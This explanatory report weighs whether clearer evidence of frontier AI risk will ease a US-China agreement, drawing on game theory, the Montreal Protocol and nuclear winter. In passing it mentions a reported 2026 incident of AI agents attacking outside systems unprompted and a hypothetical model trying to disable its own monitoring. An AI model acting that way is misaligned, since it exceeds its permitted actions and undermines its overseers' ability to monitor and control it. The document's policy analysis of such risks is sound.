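# The argument that clearer AI risks will make international agreement easier later

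## The argument and what it assumes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Since 2023 many researchers, and the heads of several of those companies, have warned that later systems could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use one to make a biological weapon, or people might become unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, which is called loss of control. Either disaster would spread across borders, so some people have proposed international agreements to limit frontier AI. Some proposals would cap the computing power used to train a system. Others would impose a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. As of December 2026, no treaty sets such a limit for the United States or China.

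Many supporters of an AI treaty expect it to become easier to reach. They argue that governments are holding back because the danger is still uncertain, and will act once researchers show it more clearly, as governments did in the 1980s over the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### The argument in five steps

In its strongest form the argument asks for no generosity. Each government need care only about its own country, and the two leading ones may go on distrusting each other about everything else. An AI system that escaped control would endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals, so both have a selfish reason to avoid it. From there the argument runs:

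1. Evidence accumulates. As systems grow more capable, experiments and incidents show more clearly how dangerous they are.
2. Experts converge on a reading of that evidence.
3. The governments that matter, above all those in Washington and Beijing, come to believe it, and each knows that the other does.
4. Given that belief, restraint by both sides looks better to each government than racing, that is, than building more capable systems as fast as it can.
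5. The governments conclude an agreement, and it takes effect before a catastrophe.

One can accept any four of these steps and still reject the fifth. Being fairly confident in each step also doesn't justify much confidence in the whole argument. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

For agreement to be easier later than it is now, the effect of growing evidence also has to outweigh everything else that changes in the meantime, such as the money companies have invested, the uses armies have found and the number of states able to build the systems. The argument depends on the risk being real. If frontier AI turns out to be controllable, better evidence will remove the case for a treaty, and a proponent should be content with that. The argument is harder to defend if the danger is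 real but the evidence stays mixed.

### Three versions and their proponents

The gradual version of the argument is modeled on the response to ozone depletion, in which scientists settled the facts and governments followed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that countries other than the leading two will sign "once they understand AI risks better". It states this forecast plainly, but it also includes economic sanctions as a fallback and acknowledges that an agreement faces significant political obstacles today.

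*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, July 2026) gives a more confident account, in which "the major powers are beginning to agree" about four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. It cites national laws and draft rules that single out systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more, and a May remark by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. But neither power has to give up anything it wanted for itself to keep a weapon from terrorists. Loss of control is the danger that would require the powers to restrain themselves, and the article acknowledges that it is the most debated of the four.

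A second version of the argument relies on a crisis to make agreement possible. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the rivalry between the United States and China makes binding coordination close to impossible at present, but that an AI crisis "could create a narrow opening". They cite earlier crises in nuclear power, banking and computer security. They think a significant disruption will "likely be required" to break the deadlock, but not that one would suffice: "Crises themselves guarantee neither progress on governance nor good practice." In their view, the outcome depends on treaty drafts, technical bodies and diplomatic channels that governments have prepared beforehand, and the opening closes as attention moves on. This version therefore doesn't require gradual agreement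 among experts, but it does assume a disaster of the right size and preparation before the evidence arrives.

The version about experts' beliefs appears in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of when the parties to an AI treaty should relax its limits. Finke writes, "We think that beliefs around AI risk will converge over time", and expects this to happen because the risks will become more apparent. The forecast is one sentence in a passage on future research, and Finke gives no date or evidence for it. Just before it, Finke predicts that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would find many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Finke also does not make the treaty depend on convergence. Because AI progress is fast and exponential, whereas ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, Finke would have the limits in force from the beginning, while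 the parties work out what would justify lifting them.

Even full agreement among researchers might not settle much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarizes points on which AI researchers across the world agree, and is meant to help governments that want to coordinate. But it says that scientific progress may not be "sufficient, or even the main bottleneck". It notes that researchers had predicted some prominent AI incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them. In those cases, agreement among experts had not changed the companies' incentives.

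Other proponents put more weight on what happens once governments believe in the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of two competing states to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence comes to serve each state's own interest as the perceived cost of losing control rises. Roussel and colleagues also think that this perceived cost is rising, and that the conditions for a moratorium "may be closer than is commonly assumed". (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.) Their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024: open letters, opinion polls, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and new government institutes for AI safety. Wilkinson and colleagues follow events further and see the opposite trend, with the United States shielding its industry from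 hard regulation and the European Union and Britain turning towards competitiveness. The model does not address whether rivals will come to share a belief, because it treats the cost of a disaster as an objective quantity that is the same for both states, and the paper leaves differing beliefs to future work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made the argument bluntly in early 2025. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that cooperation with China would take "really strong evidence" of a threat to every country, and that developing this evidence should be the "number one task" of people who wanted a pause. He was not confident that it would work, saying that truly compelling evidence could "maybe" change things and that he could imagine treaties making the world 10 per cent safer.

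Amodei had named evidence as what might change the strategic situation, so his later essays are a small test of the idea. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable" and asked for binding regulation at home. In September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being told to, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, with coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments as a last step, "to the extent this is possible". In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted safety talks with China alongside continued limits on chip exports. The evidence had changed his view of how fast AI should be developed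 much more than his view of the rivalry. He is one person, with a company to run, and governments may respond differently.

### Why belief in the danger may not be enough

A government can bind all the competitors in its country. As Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk, one law can cover OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, so each knows the others must follow it too. No higher authority can bind the United States and China, so a treaty between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side would prefer keeping it to breaking it. Other states can threaten sanctions, but they must then find it worthwhile to impose them.

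Each country has a lasting incentive to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. If every other country stops building dangerous systems, the one that carries on lives in a safer world and also takes the lead. With two countries, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. An assurance game is more hopeful because each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to restrain itself, and racing if it does not.

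If governments change their beliefs about the danger, the dilemma can become the assurance game. The table uses invented numbers to show one government's payoffs, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric. In the right-hand column, both governments have come to believe that if anyone races, everyone has an expected loss of 2.

| What the two governments do | Racing seems safe | Racing seems dangerous to all |
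|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| This one races, the rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |
| This one holds back, the rival races | 0 | −2 |

In the column where racing seems safe, each side gets 4 from racing and 3 from restraint if its rival holds back. If the rival races, it gets 2 from racing and 0 from restraint. Racing is better in both cases, so both sides race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Once racing seems dangerous to everyone, restraint is better if the rival holds back (3 versus 2), but racing is still better if the rival races (0 versus −2).

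In this example, the feared loss has to exceed 1, the margin by which racing alone used to beat mutual restraint, for the governments to escape the prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that sincerely expected a loss of 0.5 would still be in one. Above 1, there are two stable outcomes, both sides holding back and both sides racing. Further evidence about AI may not decide between them, because each government now needs evidence about the other. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, therefore study ways for each country to check that the other is keeping its commitments. Trust stops mattering only if the danger looks so great that joining a race already under way would make a country worse off.

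The table also assumes that a country racing alone is in as much danger as two countries racing each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the best humans in every cognitive task), begin with the same four payoffs. When they add the dangers of a race, they lower only the payoff for both sides racing, from 2 to 1. The dilemma remains, because racing still has the higher payoff whether the other side holds back (4 versus 3) or races (1 versus 0). Two more changes produce an assurance game. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain lasting dominance, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation lowers the risks and may ease military tension. They therefore judge cooperation "far from unrealistic" if the leading nations come to understand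 the risks.

The effect of clearer evidence depends on which danger it shows. If it shows that haste is dangerous, a country with a comfortable lead can still hope to slow down near the end and finish safely, so racing without an agreement keeps its appeal. Amodei reasoned this way in early 2025, arguing that with a two-year lead over China, the United States could spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. To make racing less attractive, the evidence would have to show that even a careful leader would probably lose control of its systems, which is much harder to demonstrate.

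Belief in danger can also help hold an agreement together after states sign it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) ties an agreement's stability to what the first state to defect would gain. The less a head start improves a state's chance of winning the race, the safer the agreement is. The more the agreement reduces the probability of catastrophe, the more a state gives up by leaving. Finke cites a nuclear precedent, in which governments that believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive. The case is encouraging, but those inspections applied mainly to states without nuclear weapons, and the leading powers kept their weapons.

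### The case against waiting

The rival view is that agreement gets harder with time. While nobody knows who will lead, a rule that binds everyone is a reasonable gamble for all. Once the ranking is clear, the leader can see what it would give up and the follower what it would never get. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. If that is right, the obstacle is rank, and no finding about loss of control removes it. Anthropic maintains that democracies must lead in AI if they are to shape the rules. Clearer evidence can also hinder agreement because evidence that AI is dangerous often shows that it is powerful. Amodei's June 2026 essay draws on the same evidence to urge both regulation and a coalition of democracies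 that denies advanced chips to its adversaries. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states race more readily when they are sure that superintelligence can be built. The rival view assumes, however, that an early agreement was possible and would have been worth having. Amodei doubts the second assumption in his September essay, where he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

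Both views depend on questions that evidence can help answer. Did scientific findings bring about the ozone treaty, or did governments act for other reasons? What would convince Beijing of a result from an American laboratory, or Washington of a result from a Chinese one? Does knowing that a danger exists help if nobody can say at what level of capability it begins? Does support for a rule collapse when states learn who would gain from it? Does a clearer danger make winning the AI race less valuable, or does it draw attention to the value of winning? Have disasters produced lasting limits on what the leading powers do, and did the attacks by AI agents in 2026 produce any? Would convincing evidence of loss of control arrive while there was still time to negotiate?

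## What ozone science did for the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy it, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. Production of the controlled chemicals has since fallen by about 99 per cent. This success is the model for the gradual version of the argument about AI, in which proof of the risks comes before agreement.

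Popular accounts often garble the order of events. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from a Geneva science foundation, the Protocol comes two months before the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. It actually came more than two years after. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a brief from a Canadian policy institute, presents the American ban on CFC spray cans as a response to the hole, though the ban is seven years older. Even Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, otherwise a careful legal history, credits an assessment from 1988 with helping to prepare negotiations that had ended in 1987. The sequence was this:

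| Date | What scientists knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone. Nobody has measured a loss. | Nothing yet |
| 1978 | The theory has gained support, still without a measured loss. | The United States bans most CFC spray cans, as do a few other countries. |
| March 1985 | Forecasts of eventual loss vary widely. | The Vienna Convention promises research and cooperation but sets no limits. |
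| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues report a deep springtime loss over Antarctica. Its cause is unknown. | Formal talks on limits open in December 1986. |
| September 1987 | Models predict future losses. Scientists still dispute the cause of the hole. | The Montreal Protocol requires a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1999. |
| Late 1987 to March 1988 | An Antarctic expedition and the Ozone Trends Panel tie the hole to CFCs and find losses over the northern hemisphere. | Countries begin to ratify. |
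| June 1990 | Scientists now expect the hole to be permanent unless chlorine levels fall. | In London, the parties agree to end CFC production by 2000. |

### A treaty before the proof

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, studied what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. The gases are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules, because it survives each reaction. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

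This was a hypothesis, but American consumers responded by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and, as a result, public health. The spray-can ban followed in 1978.

The evidence for ozone loss then got weaker. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the chemical company DuPont, recounts how the US National Academy of Sciences first predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent but by 1983 expected only 2 to 4 per cent. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks indicated that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. The danger was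 real throughout these years, yet the best estimate of it fell by at least three quarters. The first step of the argument about AI is that evidence of a real danger accumulates, but the ozone case shows that such evidence can also weaken for years.

Interest revived partly because CFC production had dipped but was growing again by several per cent a year. Governments were still far from agreeing on limits. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to share research. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

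Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station was about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. They blamed CFCs but had no proof, and the models of the time could not produce such a hole. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, and that it might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live.

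Daniel Albritton, a government atmospheric scientist, said in a talk some months after the signing (*Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*) that scientists had based their case for the treaty on models. They did not cite the Antarctic ozone hole or a half-finished study of global trends, because they had reached no consensus on either. The models predicted that if CFC output kept growing by 3 per cent a year, the world would lose about 10 per cent of its ozone within 75 years. A freeze would hold the average loss to 2 per cent or less, but the loss would still reach 4 per cent at the latitude of Madrid and 7 per cent at that of Oslo. These predictions were a reason for a substantial cut. Another was that CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so a modest early cut would do more good than a drastic late one.

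The negotiators therefore lacked proof, but they had a mechanism that chemists had been testing for thirteen years and models for comparing policies. GESDA's article describes the science as solid and little contested, which is truer of the chemistry than of the observations.

The proof began to arrive about two weeks after the signing, when scientists who had flown instruments into the hole on a converted spy plane announced that they had found high levels of chlorine there. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had reanalysed the existing measurements, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. It also attributed the hole to CFCs. The panel's report is dated one day after the US Senate approved the treaty.

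These results showed that the models behind the treaty had been too optimistic. Chlorine in the stratosphere was at about three parts per billion and rising. Scientists calculated that even if it stopped rising, the hole would return every year, and that ozone would recover only if chlorine fell to two parts per billion. Halving CFC production could not achieve that. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to a complete phase-out.

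The ozone hole had a political effect even before scientists explained it. Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", and the stalemate of the early 1980s ended soon after Farman's paper. An alarming observation that nobody could explain seems to have made governments more willing to act on a theory they already had, even though that theory had not predicted the hole.

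### Why governments signed

The scientific findings alone cannot explain why the United States pushed for deep cuts, because Britain had access to the same papers and opposed strong limits until after the Protocol. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, but Benedick says that the British government stopped funding the Antarctic mission for political reasons, leaving American chemical manufacturers to provide the money.

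Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who gathered information, took it to governments and companies, and sometimes took control of decision-making channels. According to Haas, the network's most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, which then changed the situation for other governments and firms, so it did not have to convince everybody. But the network included some of the people whose decisions it is supposed to explain. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If the negotiators count as members of the network, its influence on American policy is less surprising.

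Benedick stresses that governments made a judgement under uncertainty, weighing the risk of acting on a mistaken theory against the risk of waiting and deciding that waiting was worse. This is a persuasive account of what the negotiators did, and Albritton confirms the part about the science. It explains less well why other governments weighed the same risks and wanted to wait. The main opponent was the European Community, whose chemical firms were so close to its officials that the Americans once came across an official negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

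How people presented the findings also mattered. Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, emphasizes the role of "knowledge brokers", who translated the science for policymakers. A review by India Environment Portal, *Science backs the politically correct*, contrasts the account based on expert networks with Litfin's, in which knowledge and power shape each other and much depends on who frames a result. For example, a forecast of a small average loss sounds tolerable, but EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up, which makes any smaller cut look like continued damage. Opponents inside the Reagan administration suggested instead that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Benedick thinks the ridicule that followed helped lead President Reagan to decide personally in favour of strong controls.

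Sunstein, drawing on the economist Scott Barrett, has a simpler explanation: the treaty's benefits far exceeded its cost. The EPA estimated that if every country carried out the Protocol, the United States would gain $3,575 billion (in 1985 dollars), mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. If only the United States made the cuts, it would still gain $1,373 billion for the same cost. The United States therefore didn't face a prisoner's dilemma, because it was better off making the cuts whatever other countries did.

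The estimated benefits were so much larger than the costs that the Americans could act before the theory was proven. Suppose the theory had a probability *p* of being right, and the money would be wasted if it was wrong. Acting alone was worthwhile if *p* × 1,373 exceeded 21, or if *p* was above about 1.5 per cent. For the full treaty, the threshold was about 0.6 per cent. The EPA's benefits run to 2165 and depend on debatable assumptions about the value of future lives. But even with a tenth of those benefits, acting alone would have been worthwhile at a probability of about 15 per cent, and by 1987 few atmospheric scientists would have put the probability that low.

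A treaty was still worth having because unilateral cuts would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected a 15.7 per cent loss of ozone by 2050 without controls, 10.4 per cent if only the United States acted and 1.9 per cent under the Protocol. By 2100 American action alone would have made almost no difference (a loss of 49 per cent instead of 50), because other countries' emissions would have grown so much.

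There is reason to doubt that these calculations drove events. Sunstein reports that a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers settled a dispute within the administration in 1987, but the Americans had entered the talks in late 1986 wanting deep cuts. Edward Parson, a historian of the treaty whom Sunstein cites, gives most credit for the 50 per cent figure to a group of activist American officials. They opened with an extreme demand, a 95 per cent cut, and held to it through months of opposition at home and abroad. The low cost seems to have helped them defend their position, but it does not seem to be why they took it. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change, and one could say the same of losing control of AI.

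Accounts of why DuPont gave up CFCs often credit either the science or the money. In 1975 the company promised to stop making them if credible research showed they were a significant threat, and it kept the promise in March 1988, within a week of the Trends Panel's report. By then it also expected to profit from a ban. The American spray-can ban had left CFC producers with too much capacity, and real prices had been flat for over a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, which refrigerator makers could absorb because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's price. But no customer would pay the higher price while CFCs were legal, so the substitutes would have a market only if governments created one.

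Maxwell and Briscoe therefore treat DuPont's commercial interest as central to their explanation, alongside the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation. That threat was serious. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, describes a petition that compelled the EPA to plan for action long before the science was certain. DuPont officials preferred an international treaty to stricter American rules that their foreign rivals could ignore.

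The timing suggests that commercial interest was not enough by itself. CFCs had been barely profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont had already identified possible substitutes, but it opposed further limits for years. It changed its position in 1986, after two of its own scientists modelled rising production and found significant ozone loss under nearly every scenario. The substitutes were not ready either. Benedick recalls that the Protocol's targets were beyond the best technology available in 1987, and that the treaty itself made research into alternatives profitable. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, sees some truth in this but thinks it leaves out the power companies had from controlling the technology.

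None of this gave poorer countries much reason to join. "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution", an Indian diplomat told Benedick. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90 per cent of the CFCs. Trade restrictions and payments brought them in. The Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing its supplies and its export markets. The restrictions also addressed the worry, which Barrett emphasizes, that production would move to countries that had not signed. In 1990 the richer parties set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching away from CFCs. This was a side payment, meaning money, technology or access that leaves a party better off under an agreement. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable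 Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). In GESDA's article the political scientist Frank Biermann says that nobody yet knows whether the payments or the trade restrictions did more.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. One case cannot prove that, but it is hard to find a stage at which scientific evidence alone changed policy. Europe's shift after 1988 looks most like a case of clearer evidence making agreement easier, since governments that had resisted a 50 per cent cut were asking for a complete phase-out soon after seeing the Trends Panel's findings. But at about the same time, Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer that had done much to shape its government's resistance, realized that it could make money from substitutes.

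### How new findings tightened the limits

The negotiators had planned for their own ignorance. They scheduled a scientific review for 1989 and a meeting to reconsider the limits in 1990 before they knew what the Antarctic expedition would find. The procedure has changed in detail since then, but it works like this:

1. At least every four years, the parties must reassess the treaty's limits in the light of current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information.
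2. Before each reassessment, panels of experts prepare reports. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, organized the first four panels in 1988, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. There are now three, because a single panel handles both technology and economics.
3. The experts do not represent their governments. They set out options without advising on policy, and governments cannot censor what they publish. Tolba also brought in engineers from companies that had pledged to give up the chemicals, since they knew which replacements worked.
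4. If the parties want to cut a listed chemical faster, they make what the treaty calls an adjustment. They try for consensus, and failing that they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and needs no new ratification.
5. If they want to control a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

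The parties have adjusted the protocol at six of their meetings and amended it five times, and the list of controlled chemicals has grown from 8 to more than 90.

The difference between the fourth and fifth steps explains much of the treaty's speed. Ordinarily, a government that dislikes a new finding can decline to sign anything further. Under the adjustment rule, it has already agreed to tighter limits on chemicals it has accepted as dangerous, and it can escape them only by leaving the treaty. The technology panels mattered too, because evidence that a substitute worked could bring forward a deadline, as new ozone findings could.

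Parties to the protocol report their production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals every year, and outsiders can check the totals against atmospheric measurements. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced them to illegal production in China, and the Chinese government took some steps against it.

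So the Protocol is a poor precedent for waiting for the evidence before acting. It better supports Finke's proposal that states first put limits on AI into force, then learn what would justify changing them. States would still need to reach a first agreement, and the conditions for reaching one matter.

### Where AI differs

Restricting CFCs was cheap because they were a billion-dollar-a-year product in a vastly larger economy, and only one of DuPont's many products. Limits on frontier AI would restrict the main product of some leading developers and a technology that the US and Chinese governments both count on for growth. By the same break-even calculation used for ozone, a government that cares only about its expected gains should accept a restraint if the probability that the danger is real exceeds the restraint's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. For the Protocol, that ratio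 was well under one in a hundred. If a limit on AI cost half as much as the disaster it would prevent, a government would have to think the disaster more likely than not to accept the limit.

A proponent can fairly answer that a country might lose everything if it lost control of AI, so even an expensive limit would pass the test at a low probability. The arithmetic is right, but it requires an estimate of the harm. American officials in 1987 could make one by multiplying a forecast of ozone loss by known rates of skin cancer. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the harm from an AI system that escapes control, so each government can choose a figure that suits it.

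The gains from acting alone on AI are probably smaller too. By the EPA's figures, the United States could secure almost two fifths of the Montreal Protocol's benefits by acting alone. If it stopped developing frontier AI and China did not, the danger from Chinese systems would remain and the American lead would shrink. A unilateral halt might slow the race or set an example, but those benefits are far less reliable than the ones from acting alone on ozone.

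CFCs also had replacements that did the same job, and it is unclear what would count as a replacement for frontier AI. Narrower systems could do some of the same tasks. The closest equivalent would be a design that people could reliably control and that was nearly as useful as the designs a treaty restricted. If developers had such a design, they would lose little from limits on the others, and a company that led in making it might lobby for those limits, as DuPont did for limits on CFCs. Finding one could therefore help the case for a treaty at least as much as another demonstration of danger, though it might also persuade governments that they no longer need a treaty.

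Armed forces used ozone-depleting chemicals, but Andersen and colleagues describe how these forces came to see ozone depletion as a security risk, dropped specifications that required the chemicals, and helped develop alternatives. They could do this because a country with plenty of CFCs had no advantage in war over a country without them. A state deciding whether to limit AI has to consider how much it would give up compared with its rival, as well as whether both would be safer. The politics of CFCs were also easier, because the fiercest arguments were between the United States and its European allies, and relations with the Soviet Union were improving.

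Scientists can measure the state of the ozone layer and the amount of chlorine in it, and people on both sides of a dispute can check the results with their own instruments. An AI treaty could limit computing power, which is also measurable. But computing power is only a loose measure of danger, because better methods let developers build a more capable system with the same amount. There is no agreed unit for how close a system is to escaping control, so an expert panel advising the parties to an AI treaty would have more trouble saying how much to tighten a limit.

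Frontier AI development is about as concentrated as the production of ozone-depleting chemicals was. The Stimson Center cites a count of 15 manufacturers when the ozone hole first caused concern, and DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of world capacity. A proponent can argue that this concentration makes an AI treaty easier in one respect, because an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover almost all the important developers and would not need a fund to win over a hundred other countries, at least at first.

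This is a good reply to anyone who says that AI is too widespread to control, but it does not show that the producers would want an agreement. In the 1980s the CFC industry was as concentrated in Europe as in the United States, and in Europe this helped to block a treaty, because a few firms with a common interest could sit on national delegations and speak for whole industries. DuPont's size helped the negotiators only after the company decided that limits would be profitable. The leading AI companies have no prospect yet of profiting from limits, and the governments that could overrule them each fear falling behind the other.

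## How rival governments come to believe the same findings

The argument about AI works only if experts agree on what the evidence means and rival governments believe them. The American and Chinese governments have more reason to distrust findings from each other's laboratories than the allies who argued over ozone did.

### From a laboratory result to common knowledge

Suppose researchers at an American company find that one of their models tries to disable its own monitoring. Other teams have to replicate the result, preferably on systems they control, because a foreign government can otherwise blame a badly designed test. Somebody then has to combine it with hundreds of other results, some of which contradict it, and judge how great the danger is. Governments may then endorse that judgement, which commits officials who never read the papers. Endorsement can be slow. For example, 195 governments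 approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, in a process that typically takes five to seven years (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024).

Even if both governments privately accept the finding, they may lack common knowledge of it. A belief is common knowledge when each side holds it, knows that the other holds it, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

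Under the invented payoffs used earlier for two governments that think racing is dangerous, each may still do better by racing if it is unsure whether the other sees the danger. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2*p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A rival that still thinks racing is safe will race, so a government convinced of the danger should race too unless it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival is also convinced. Two governments could both believe in the danger, each think there is a 60 per cent chance that the other does, and both race.

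More experiments would help these governments only if each could see that the other was persuaded. Announcing their beliefs might not be enough, because in this game each side gains if the other holds back, whatever it plans to do itself. A government that meant to race would therefore also say it was worried.

### Whose experts governments listen to

In his study of the ozone negotiations, Peter Haas credited a network of scientists and officials, which he calls an epistemic community. Members of such a community are recognized experts who share values, beliefs about the problem's causes, standards for judging evidence, and preferred policies. According to Haas, they gain influence when officials face a technical problem and are unsure where their country's interests lie. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments may come to see their interests similarly, without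 becoming more generous. For AI, researchers in Beijing and Washington who judge evidence by the same standards would each have to persuade their own officials.

In 2003, David Cash, William Clark and colleagues proposed three tests for whether scientific advice will influence policy. The advice has to be salient (relevant to a decision somebody faces), credible (technically sound in the eyes of its users) and legitimate (produced by a process that seems fair to people with different interests and values). An assessment that does better on one test can do worse on another. Pouget and colleagues point out that involving officials in the drafting makes them more likely to accept the result, but can slow the work and dilute it. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of compromise. A narrow focus on the most advanced AI would allow faster work, but it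 could frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. Pouget and colleagues count China among these countries.

One objection to Haas is that governments pick the experts who suit them. They appoint their advisers, pay for much of the research and decide whom to ignore. Britain and the United States had the same ozone papers but wanted different treaties. The objection is hard to test, because a government that experts have persuaded looks much like one that chose experts who already agreed with it. The best tests are cases where the findings went against what a government was already doing.

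### Nuclear winter

In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists reached similar conclusions about the effects of nuclear war while both their governments were still building nuclear weapons. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war would produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. In December 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, published a model in which a war of several thousand megatons could cool the land to between −15 and −25 °C. That year Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the computing centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, also found severe cooling with a three-dimensional climate model. Scientists from the two countries discussed the findings in public over a satellite link between Washington and Moscow.

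The Soviet result was a weaker replication than it sounds, because the model was derived from an American one. No one could test the forecast, either. By 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider were using better models to argue that the cooling would be much milder and the most apocalyptic outcomes very unlikely. More recent climate models have revived the concern. Scientists in the two blocs had agreed early on an estimate that was later revised down and then up.

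People still dispute whether the nuclear winter findings changed policy. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models made by Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus" to act. The timing fits his account, since the world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986 and the superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in 1987. But Gorbachev was looking back after more than a decade, and he had other reasons to want an end to the arms race, including its cost. The 1987 treaty also left tens of thousands of warheads in place, far more than would be enough to cause a nuclear winter according to the models.

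The finding changed few minds in Washington. The Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of a nuclear winter made deterrence more important and strengthened the case for missile defence, both of which it already favoured. Some Americans suspected that Moscow was promoting the research abroad to weaken support for Western weapons. The Soviet response gives Haas some support, if Gorbachev's memory is reliable. The American response seems closer to the objection, because officials accepted that the danger was possible and used it to support their existing policy.

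### The standing assessments of AI

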